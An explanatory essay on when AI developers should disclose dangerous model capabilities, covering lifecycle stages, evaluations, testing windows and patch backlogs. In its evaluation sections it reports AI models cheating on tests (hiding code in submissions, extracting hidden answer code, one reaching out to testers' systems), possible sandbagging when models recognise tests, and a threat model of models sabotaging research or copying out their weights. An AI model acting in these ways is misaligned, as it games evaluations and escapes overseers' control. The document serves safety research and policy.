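# When AI developers should disclose what their models can do

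## The stages of a model's life and the points at which its capabilities can be disclosed

Capability disclosure means telling someone outside the team that tested an AI model what the model can do. The recipient may be the developer's own management, a regulator, a government laboratory, the maintainers of software that the model could attack, or the public. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their models in stages over many months and learn what a model can do gradually, often before any customer can use it. Recipients need time to tighten security, repair software or write rules, so the central question is when developers should tell each of them for the disclosure to come early enough.

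### Dangerous capabilities and how developers look for them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. One example is exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It did so in the model's system card, the public document on tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a model. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair the flaws.

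In biology, the concern is mostly about how much a model can help a person. Under Anthropic's policy, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to get weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

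CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds, levels of capability set in advance at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a report. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also describe the tests they run and what they do with the results. Applying a threshold takes judgement. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed CB-1 and applied strong protections anyway. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, citing weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. A statement that a model has crossed a threshold therefore reports a decision made on a particular day, perhaps weeks after the first evidence came in.

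Evidence of what a model can do comes from evaluations, which are structured tests. In cyber security, testers may have a model attack a practice network or look for flaws in real software. In biology, they may compare the model's answers to written questions with experts' answers, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model's help than without it.

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing at the time of use. Refusals can get in the way, because a model that declines every question about pathogens will fail a biology test even if it could answer them. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety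 Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a passage in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. That caution seems warranted because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges, people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. For the purpose of setting dates, discovery is the moment a developer has evidence that a model has, or may have, a dangerous capability, which can be long before the developer is certain.

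A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk. The developer can take some mitigations itself, such as guarding the model against theft, training it to refuse, screening requests with a second program called a classifier, and limiting who gets access. Others depend on people who may never have heard of the model, such as the maintainer who patches a browser or the company that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

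### From planned compute to public release

Development begins when the developer decides how much compute to use for training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Nobody can use the model at this stage, and management and researchers can only forecast its capabilities from the performance of earlier or smaller models.

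In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Only the training team and a few colleagues can normally run it. They save snapshots during training and can test them, so they have a rough idea of the model's abilities before training ends. The weights are also worth stealing from this point on, and theft is one of several risks that begin before release.

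Post-training is the further training that makes the base model useful. Developers show it worked examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this training with tests until the model meets their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. An estimate of a model's abilities based on its training compute, or on a test at the end of pre-training, can therefore be out of date before the project ends. Researchers and evaluators have access to the model at this stage, and management learns what they choose or are required to report.

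Internal deployment follows, often while post-training continues. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any model that performs privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use the model. Internal deployment therefore ends at release under the first, narrower definition, but under the second it can continue for years afterwards, as can the need to report on it.

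With Mythos Preview, for example, early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. Once staff have access to a model, hundreds or thousands of them may know from daily use roughly how good it is, while people outside the company may not know that it exists.

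Some models may never leave this stage. Stix and colleagues predicted this in 2025, arguing that a company gains more from automating its own research than from selling access. More recently, safety has become another reason. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 Axios report on the gap between the power of AI systems and human control of them. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people inside the companies discussed whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Most of this comes from people the summary does not name, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

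Release means making the model available outside the company. In a limited release, the developer chooses the users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cyber security. It also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their findings in its own risk assessment. Those testers therefore knew something about the model's abilities before Anthropic published the system card. The card was the first Anthropic had published for a model without putting that model on general sale.

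In a public release, anyone who signs up can use the model through a chat product or an interface that lets other companies build on it. The number of people probing it rises from perhaps thousands to millions, and some will find abilities or ways around the safeguards that the developer missed. The developer can still see much of what users do, and can change the safeguards or withdraw access.

Later updates can change what a model can do. A developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools. "Scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and act over many steps, can make it considerably more capable without changing its weights. Some companies therefore schedule new tests. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, requires an assessment at least every six months to detect such improvements.

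Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines, remove its refusals and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Testing before the weights are published therefore has to account for such changes, and OpenAI's framework gives release of the weights as a case in which evaluators should fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

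### When a developer can disclose, and to whom

Most of the times when a developer could tell someone about a model's capability are tied to stages in the model's life, and the rest are scheduled dates or follow unforeseen events.

| Disclosure point | What fixes the date | What the developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Management approves a training run | Planned compute, expected abilities, planned safeguards |
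| Discovery | Testers find evidence of a dangerous capability | Early results, often from an unfinished version |
| Start of internal deployment | Staff begin to use the model in their work | Results so far, permitted uses, monitoring |
| A period before release | A count back from the planned release | Near-final results, proposed safeguards |
| Release | Chosen users, or the public, gain access | Results for the released version, safeguards in force |
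| Fixed calendar | A set date, such as the end of a quarter | The state of all models, including unreleased ones |
| After an incident | The developer learns of a theft, misuse or failure | What happened and what the model proved able to do |

Some of these dates are much firmer than others. The end of a quarter is fixed, but a developer can postpone a release, which also postpones any deadline set a certain time before it. Discovery may have no single date. Anthropic, for example, evaluates several snapshots of a model, looks at trends across training and gathers comments from staff, then passes the material to a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination. Internal deployment begins on a particular day, but the system that staff use keeps changing afterward as the developer trains it further and connects it to more company software.

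Rules can combine these points. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report on internal models whenever their use changes significantly and at least every 90 days. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led AI project might protect itself, includes a mechanism for reporting whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list. A rule can also use compute as a stand-in for capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until the order was revoked in January 2025.

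Recipients differ in what they can do with capability results and in how much detail they need. Company leadership can act within hours by restricting access, improving security or halting a training run. It needs early results, even uncertain ones, because it has to decide first. A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services, can ask questions, compare companies and enforce legal duties. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, says that without reports to regulators, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

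Government testers, chiefly the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), want access as well as information. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, and that government specialists found ways around the classifiers, which the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards. Such access also lets testers check written reports against the model itself, which outsiders can rarely do.

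Defenders have narrower needs. A description of the flaw that a model found in a web browser helps the browser's maintainer much more than the model's score on a hacking test. A company that makes DNA to order would want to know which kinds of request are now suspicious. Disclosure to the public allows scrutiny and some preparation. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives the example of a model that can produce a perfectly realistic photograph of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be suitably wary of photographs.

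### Confidential reports and public documents

A developer may describe the same model in a confidential report to a regulator and in a public system card, but the two have different readers and carry different risks. The report can include failed safeguards, details of dangerous test results and commercial plans. Publishing this material could help attackers or competitors, so the developer has reason to summarise it or leave it out of the system card. A regulator can also use provisional findings about a model still in training, whereas a system card generally describes a finished version. The system card for Mythos Preview reports on the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, although staff had begun with an earlier one.

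The two acts can therefore happen on different days. For instance, Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer first tell auditors and regulators which family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. METR draws a comparison with zero-day flaws, where responsible disclosure does not require a researcher to announce a flaw on the day they find it. The comparison holds only in part. The researcher customarily tells the software's maintainer privately, and the maintainer can remove the flaw. No outside party can remove a capability from someone else's model, so a period of confidentiality is useful to the extent that those told can act in some other way.

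Company frameworks already treat disclosure to governments and disclosure to the public separately, with varying firmness. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This information may include evaluation results and mitigation plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage, which sets no deadline, and gave it half marks for vague language. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR reproduces and Anthropic replaced in February 2026, had a separate trigger for each audience. Anthropic would notify a US government body if a model required protections above the company's standard level, and would publish summaries of its capability reports when it deployed a model. The government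 could therefore have learned of a capability while the model was still in testing, and the public might have learned of it months later, or never if Anthropic didn't deploy the model.

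## When a developer can know that a model has a dangerous capability

If a rule requires developers to disclose a dangerous capability when they discover it, it must define when discovery happens. Discovery is hard to date because the evidence comes in stages: forecasts before training, quick tests during training, longer evaluations near its end, outside testing, and findings after release. The earliest evidence leaves the most time to act but is the least reliable.

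### Forecasts and early tests

Before training a model, a developer can plot the test scores of earlier or smaller models against their training compute and estimate how much compute would take a new model past a capability threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies behind the leading developers, uses such estimates before each large increase in training. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold for which it lacks mitigations, and an outside party must approve it. Forecasting costs little compared with the training run and is done before there is a model to steal or misuse.

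Recent forecasts of cyber capability have been too low. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In software engineering, a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and found them much too conservative a month later, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

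Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts err in the other direction, by overstating what models can do on real work. It cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that models used inside the companies manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Both criticisms could be right, because a developer can underestimate next year's test score and still overestimate what that score means in practice. Averages also hide variation between tasks. In unpublished results, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A forecast is therefore a good reason to improve security or book testers early, but weak grounds for telling a regulator that a particular model will have a particular skill.

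Once training starts, the developer can run automated tests on snapshots of the model, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures or exercises in finding flaws in code. These tests take little effort, so the developer can repeat them often. METR's template sets warning scores for them well below the level of human experts and requires a full evaluation of any model that reaches one. The developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods.

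Snapshots can score too low because they have not yet learned to use tools or follow long instructions. They can also score too high, since answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than helping someone carry it out. Setting a low warning score makes developers less likely to miss a dangerous capability but causes more false alarms. Another problem is that leading models pass nearly every test, which makes it hard to tell where their abilities end. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set of software tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not do.

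### Full evaluations and late gains

In a full evaluation, the developer tries to find out what the model cannot do even when skilled people try to draw the capability out. Under METR's template, evaluators pick tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should manage. They then spend specialists' time working as an attacker with the weights would, training the model further, giving it tools and running several copies together. If the model still fails, they have strong evidence that it lacks the capability. The developer must halt further development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities. METR compared twelve company frameworks in December 2025 and found commitments to full elicitation of this kind in seven.

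Even a careful evaluation can underestimate a model if it allows too few tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI tested models with different token budgets in *More compute, more capability* (2026). About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model succeeded in attacking one of its practice networks, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. The researchers also estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. When they raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, their estimate for the same recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

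Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a fixed token budget increasingly understates progress. The effect was weaker in fields where models can't check their own work. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The budget therefore probably affects cyber results more than results in laboratory biology, where feedback is slow.

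Attackers would not need much expertise to obtain these gains. In AISI's tests on two practice networks, using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59% and took no particular technical skill. The tokens are also affordable, averaging about $10 per attempt with 50 million tokens, according to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an unsigned web summary of such tests. Evaluators have to make many attempts at many tasks, but staff time seems likely to limit them more than the cost of tokens.

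The software around a model can matter as much. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on the testers' setup.

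A model's main evaluation can become outdated when the model is trained further or given new tools. It can also become outdated when token prices fall, because ordinary users may then be able to afford budgets that the testers considered unrealistic. The model can then be more dangerous in practice even if the developer hasn't changed it. A report to a regulator should therefore state the model version, tools and token budget behind each score, and whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

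### Outside testers and findings after release

Outside testers usually get access late and for a short time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week of access. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

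More recent testing windows have also been short. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks and called its evaluation preliminary. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of documented test windows.

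Testers' findings depend on their access to the model as well as their time. Most can only send prompts and read answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers would find capabilities that prompts miss if they could train the model further or inspect its internal workings. They also expect testers with more time to overestimate capabilities less often, because those testers could repeat surprising results. Deeper access carries some risk of leaks, and longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay release. During a 20-day testing period, the developer may also change the model so much that the findings describe a version that is never released.

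Evaluators can save time by starting from what they know about an earlier model. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the new model to be an incremental development and applied the same conclusion to it. This works as long as successors are incremental, but a regulator would most want a fresh test when the jump between models is unexpectedly large.

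Some conclusions come only after release. On 5 November 2026, six weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Her reading is not a determination by Anthropic, and thezvi notes that the public version of the report omits some of the key findings.

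The acceleration came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October. So although the finding followed the release of Opus 5.5, it was mostly about capabilities the company was already using internally. Anthropic's staff might have noticed the change in July or August, METR could document it by the end of October, and the public learned of it in November.

### When a model recognises a test

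Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then refuse the task or deliberately do it badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. This makes a low score even harder to interpret, but a high score is still good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for measuring how reliably models recognise evaluations and how easily they can detect a particular benchmark. The second measurement could help a developer decide which low scores to distrust. A single figure for test recognition would be less useful, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring it in open models and finds that the results are barely correlated. For example, a model might rarely mention that it is in a test while its internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use. The paper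 recommends rewriting tests to resemble real use and comparing the results.

A model's behavior during a test also seems to depend on what it thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examines models' written reasoning and links greater compliance with the belief that a test concerns capabilities. Some kinds of test recognition may therefore do little harm to a capability test, while others could make its results unreliable.

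OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test recognition than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that the new model also did slightly worse on some biology tests and worries about sandbagging. The drop could equally be due to chance or a real loss of ability, and the scores alone are not enough to determine the cause.

### An ambiguous result: GPT-5.6 Sol

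METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to say when a developer discovered a capability. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon, which differ in how they treat the attempts in which the model cheated.

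| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low if the model could have solved the tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data left for several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Credits the model with work it avoided, and lies far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

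METR considered none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, because other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement, although it relied on the developer's own data and on a kind of extrapolation that has recently produced underestimates.

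Suppose a law required a developer to report when it discovered that a model could complete tasks lasting a full working week. If discovery meant a reliable measurement, the developer would have had nothing to report in June. In November, METR published a further assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this assessment included much longer tasks and estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks lasting about a working week. A developer waiting for tests of that length would have waited about five months.

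If discovery instead means evidence that the model *may* have the capability, the date falls in June or earlier, when the testers saw that their data allowed for a horizon of 40 hours or more. When the model cheated by extracting hidden source code from the test environment, it also showed a skill relevant to cyber security. That finding needed no estimate, and the testers could date it to the day they read the record of the attempt.

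AISI reported in July 2026 that every model in its analysis of cyber tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems.

### "Cannot rule out" as a finding

A developer can act once it can no longer show that a dangerous capability is absent, rather than wait for proof that the capability is present. Under METR's template, if evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the developer must put the corresponding mitigations in place or halt development and deployment until it can. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it applied strong protections to Mythos Preview without being sure that the model had crossed CB-1. The relevant date is then the day the developer can no longer show absence, which may come long before anyone demonstrates the capability.

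This approach makes false alarms more likely, and the developer may spend money and restrict useful work because of a capability that the model lacks. As models pass more of the available tests, "cannot rule out" could also become true of every new model. A regulator who is told only this cannot tell whether the developer saw alarming signs or merely had poor tests. The regulator would learn more from a list of what the model did, what it failed to do, and how hard the testers tried.

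A developer can still delay finding a dangerous capability by testing late, or miss it by testing badly. Evaluating models at fixed intervals helps prevent delays. METR also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. Bad testing is harder to prevent because weak elicitation produces low scores, which make the model seem to lack the capability.

### Results before and after safeguards

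A capability score also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results with and without safeguards. Developers would give the details to approved government bodies and tell the public at least whether a model has crossed a threshold.

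The result without safeguards helps a regulator estimate the harm that could follow if someone stole the weights or bypassed the refusals. It also matters for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. The result with safeguards indicates what people could obtain through the normal product. Both results are lower bounds, because testers may fail to bring out the model's full abilities or may miss a way past its protections.

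Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports up to early 2025 and rarely found results for a model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report results with safeguards, while Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators also mostly tested safeguarded models. This has since changed in some cases. For example, METR also received what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation.

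Bowen and colleagues then tested four models on chemistry. To estimate dangerous knowledge, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions, chosen because the models hardly ever refused to answer them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but answered fewer of the multiple-choice questions correctly (55% and 45%).

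A regulator who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated o1 and GPT-4o alike. If 60% were the limit for acceptable knowledge, GPT-4o would need stronger refusals before release, while the priority for o1 would be to protect its weights and look for ways around its safeguards. With only the compliance rates, the regulator could not have told o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are only an illustration. Multiple-choice chemistry questions are a poor substitute for a test of practical weapons work, and 39 requests is a small sample.

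One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, so if a model has no dangerous capabilities, its refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about the next, more capable one. Another objection is that making a version without refusals for testing creates something worth stealing. They would address this with tight security and restricted access.

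The two results also become available at different times. A developer can test a version without refusals while it is still building the safeguards, and a regulator could use that result to ask about security during training. The result with safeguards comes near release, and late changes to the safeguards may alter it. For example, OpenAI adjusted the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after finding that the refusals had become easier to circumvent. If a law requires both results in a single report, the regulator may not learn the first until the second is ready.

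## The point at which each risk can still be reduced

Early knowledge of a dangerous capability helps only if the people who must respond can finish in time. One way to check this is to calculate the slack:

slack = (date of first exposure) − (date of disclosure) − (time the mitigation takes)

First exposure is the first day the harm could happen, whether or not it does. If the slack is negative, the mitigation will not be ready by that day, and the number of days below zero is how long people go unprotected.

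In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers on day 0 that its model can exploit flaws in a common kind of software, and it plans to release the model on day 60. The defenders who maintain and run the software need 90 days to find and fix the flaws and install the fixes. If the developer tells them at discovery, the slack is 60 − 0 − 90 = −30 days. If it tells them at release, the slack is 60 − 60 − 90 = −90 days. Telling them at discovery is still too late for full protection, but it cuts the unprotected period by two thirds.

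A restricted first release delays exposure. Suppose the developer gives the model only to defenders on day 60 and waits until day 120 to release it to the public. Defenders who learned of the capability at discovery finish on day 90, 30 days before the public release. The gain disappears if a rival releases an equally capable model on day 75.

| Invented scenario | First exposure | Slack if defenders learn on day 0 | Slack if defenders learn on day 60 |
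|---|---|---|---|
| Public release on day 60 | Day 60 | −30 days | −90 days |
| Defenders only on day 60, public release on day 120 | Day 120 | +30 days | −30 days |
| The same, but a rival releases an equal model on day 75 | Day 75 | −15 days | −75 days |

In practice, the time a mitigation takes varies among defenders. A browser maker may need weeks and a hospital with old equipment may need years, so the same disclosure can be early enough for one and too late for the other. Defenders with access to the model may need less time, because they can use it to look for flaws.

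### Five routes to harm

The date of first exposure depends on how the harm would happen. A thief can act as soon as there is something to steal, but a criminal with an ordinary customer account has to wait for release.

| Route | Exposure begins | Main mitigations | Who must act | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | When the weights exist, during training | Tighter security, fewer copies, fewer people with access | The developer's security staff | The forecast capability, before training starts |
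| Internal deployment | When staff or test systems first run the model | Limits on what the model can reach, monitoring, isolated test systems | Management and the teams that run the model | What the model can do without safeguards, and how it behaves unsupervised |
| Misuse by customers | At release to those customers | Refusals, classifiers and identity checks; software repairs and DNA screening | The developer; software maintainers, network operators, DNA companies | Results with and without safeguards; for outsiders, particular flaws or suspicious requests |
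| Release of open weights | When the developer publishes the weights | Testing and delay beforehand; outside defences afterwards | The developer first, then everyone else | What the model can do after an attacker has trained it further, and the publication date |
| The same capability in a rival or open model | When another developer's model catches up | Outside defences | Defenders and governments | The capability, and how soon others may match it |

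### Theft, internal use and METR's argument

Companies, in their frameworks, and outside evaluators have mostly concentrated on testing models before release. In January 2025, METR argued that this approach treats AI models like cars or toys, whose dangers fall mainly on the people who buy them. Even while a powerful model is still inside the company, it can harm people who have never used it. Someone could steal it, or employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue unintended goals, perhaps by sabotaging research, copying its weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it. METR thinks this could happen even during training, and compares the situation to work on dangerous pathogens, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

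METR argues that a company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it from sale, and can stop the harm from internal use by ending that use. But stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist and someone may steal them.

A report made at release comes too late to help prevent theft before release. By then the model has already been exposed to theft for weeks or months, and improving security takes additional time because it may involve new hardware and working practices. Security staff therefore have to start from a forecast of what the model will be able to do. That is acceptable because guarding a model that proves harmless wastes money but does little other damage.

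Two real cases partly support METR. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as evidence that models can spread without their developers' safety checks. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Neither case involved a break-in to steal a leading closed model's weights, but the second shows that exposure can begin during a limited release, through a partner with weaker security than the developer.

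The evidence is more direct for internal deployment. The software engineer who blogs as jyn points out that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came from OpenAI's testing of a model. The attack did not require a customer to misuse the model, so a disclosure deadline tied to release would not have reduced the risk.

METR's claim that testing before release does nothing about internal misuse applies only if the tests come after internal use has begun. A company can test earlier, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review before wide staff use of Mythos Preview. A day is too short to build a monitoring system, but management can always postpone internal deployment until one is ready, although this delays the company's research. To decide whether to wait, management needs the test results before staff get access. A regulator who learns of the results a month later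 can check the decision but can't influence the first weeks of use.

METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers. It also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection, since thieves may not know what there is to steal. This is a reason to tell the security team early and the public later. METR wants companies to publish how they decide whether to train larger models and how they handle dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't ask them to publish everything. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public can believe what companies publish.

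### Misuse by customers and the time repairs take

A developer can delay release until its own safeguards are ready, though this may take a long time. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is Anthropic's May update on its programme to give about 50 partners Mythos Preview for defensive work. It says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for nearly three months.

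Other mitigations depend on people outside the company. In cyber security, someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, report it, write and release a patch, and get users to install it. According to Anthropic, a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, but by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only flaws already patched, in which case it will rise as more are patched. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

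Later figures for flaws of all severities show the backlog growing. The May count is from Anthropic's public dashboard, as reproduced in Openwall (2026), and the November count is from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

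The last row overstates the danger somewhat. Some reports are recent, maintainers may patch a flaw without telling anyone, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, which may therefore include false alarms. In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) called the shortage of patches "weird" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures without details. The dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding, so outsiders can check that the details Anthropic eventually publishes match what it originally recorded. They can't yet judge how serious the unpublished findings are.

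Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how quickly flaws are disclosed. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had found. A model that finds ten times as many flaws gives the same maintainers ten times as much work, so the time a mitigation takes depends partly on the capability itself. An earlier warning helps less if nobody also pays for more reviewers and maintainers.

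Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a generally available model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". This may be true of a browser maker with a paid security team, but it is less likely to be true of a small project run by volunteers.

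A finished patch also has to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies the period when a patch is public but many devices still lack it. During this period, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. For the Firefox patches examined, the median time from the public patch to the release containing it was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast system for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Other businesses often take weeks or months. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer because they may have fixed maintenance periods or depend on the manufacturer for updates.

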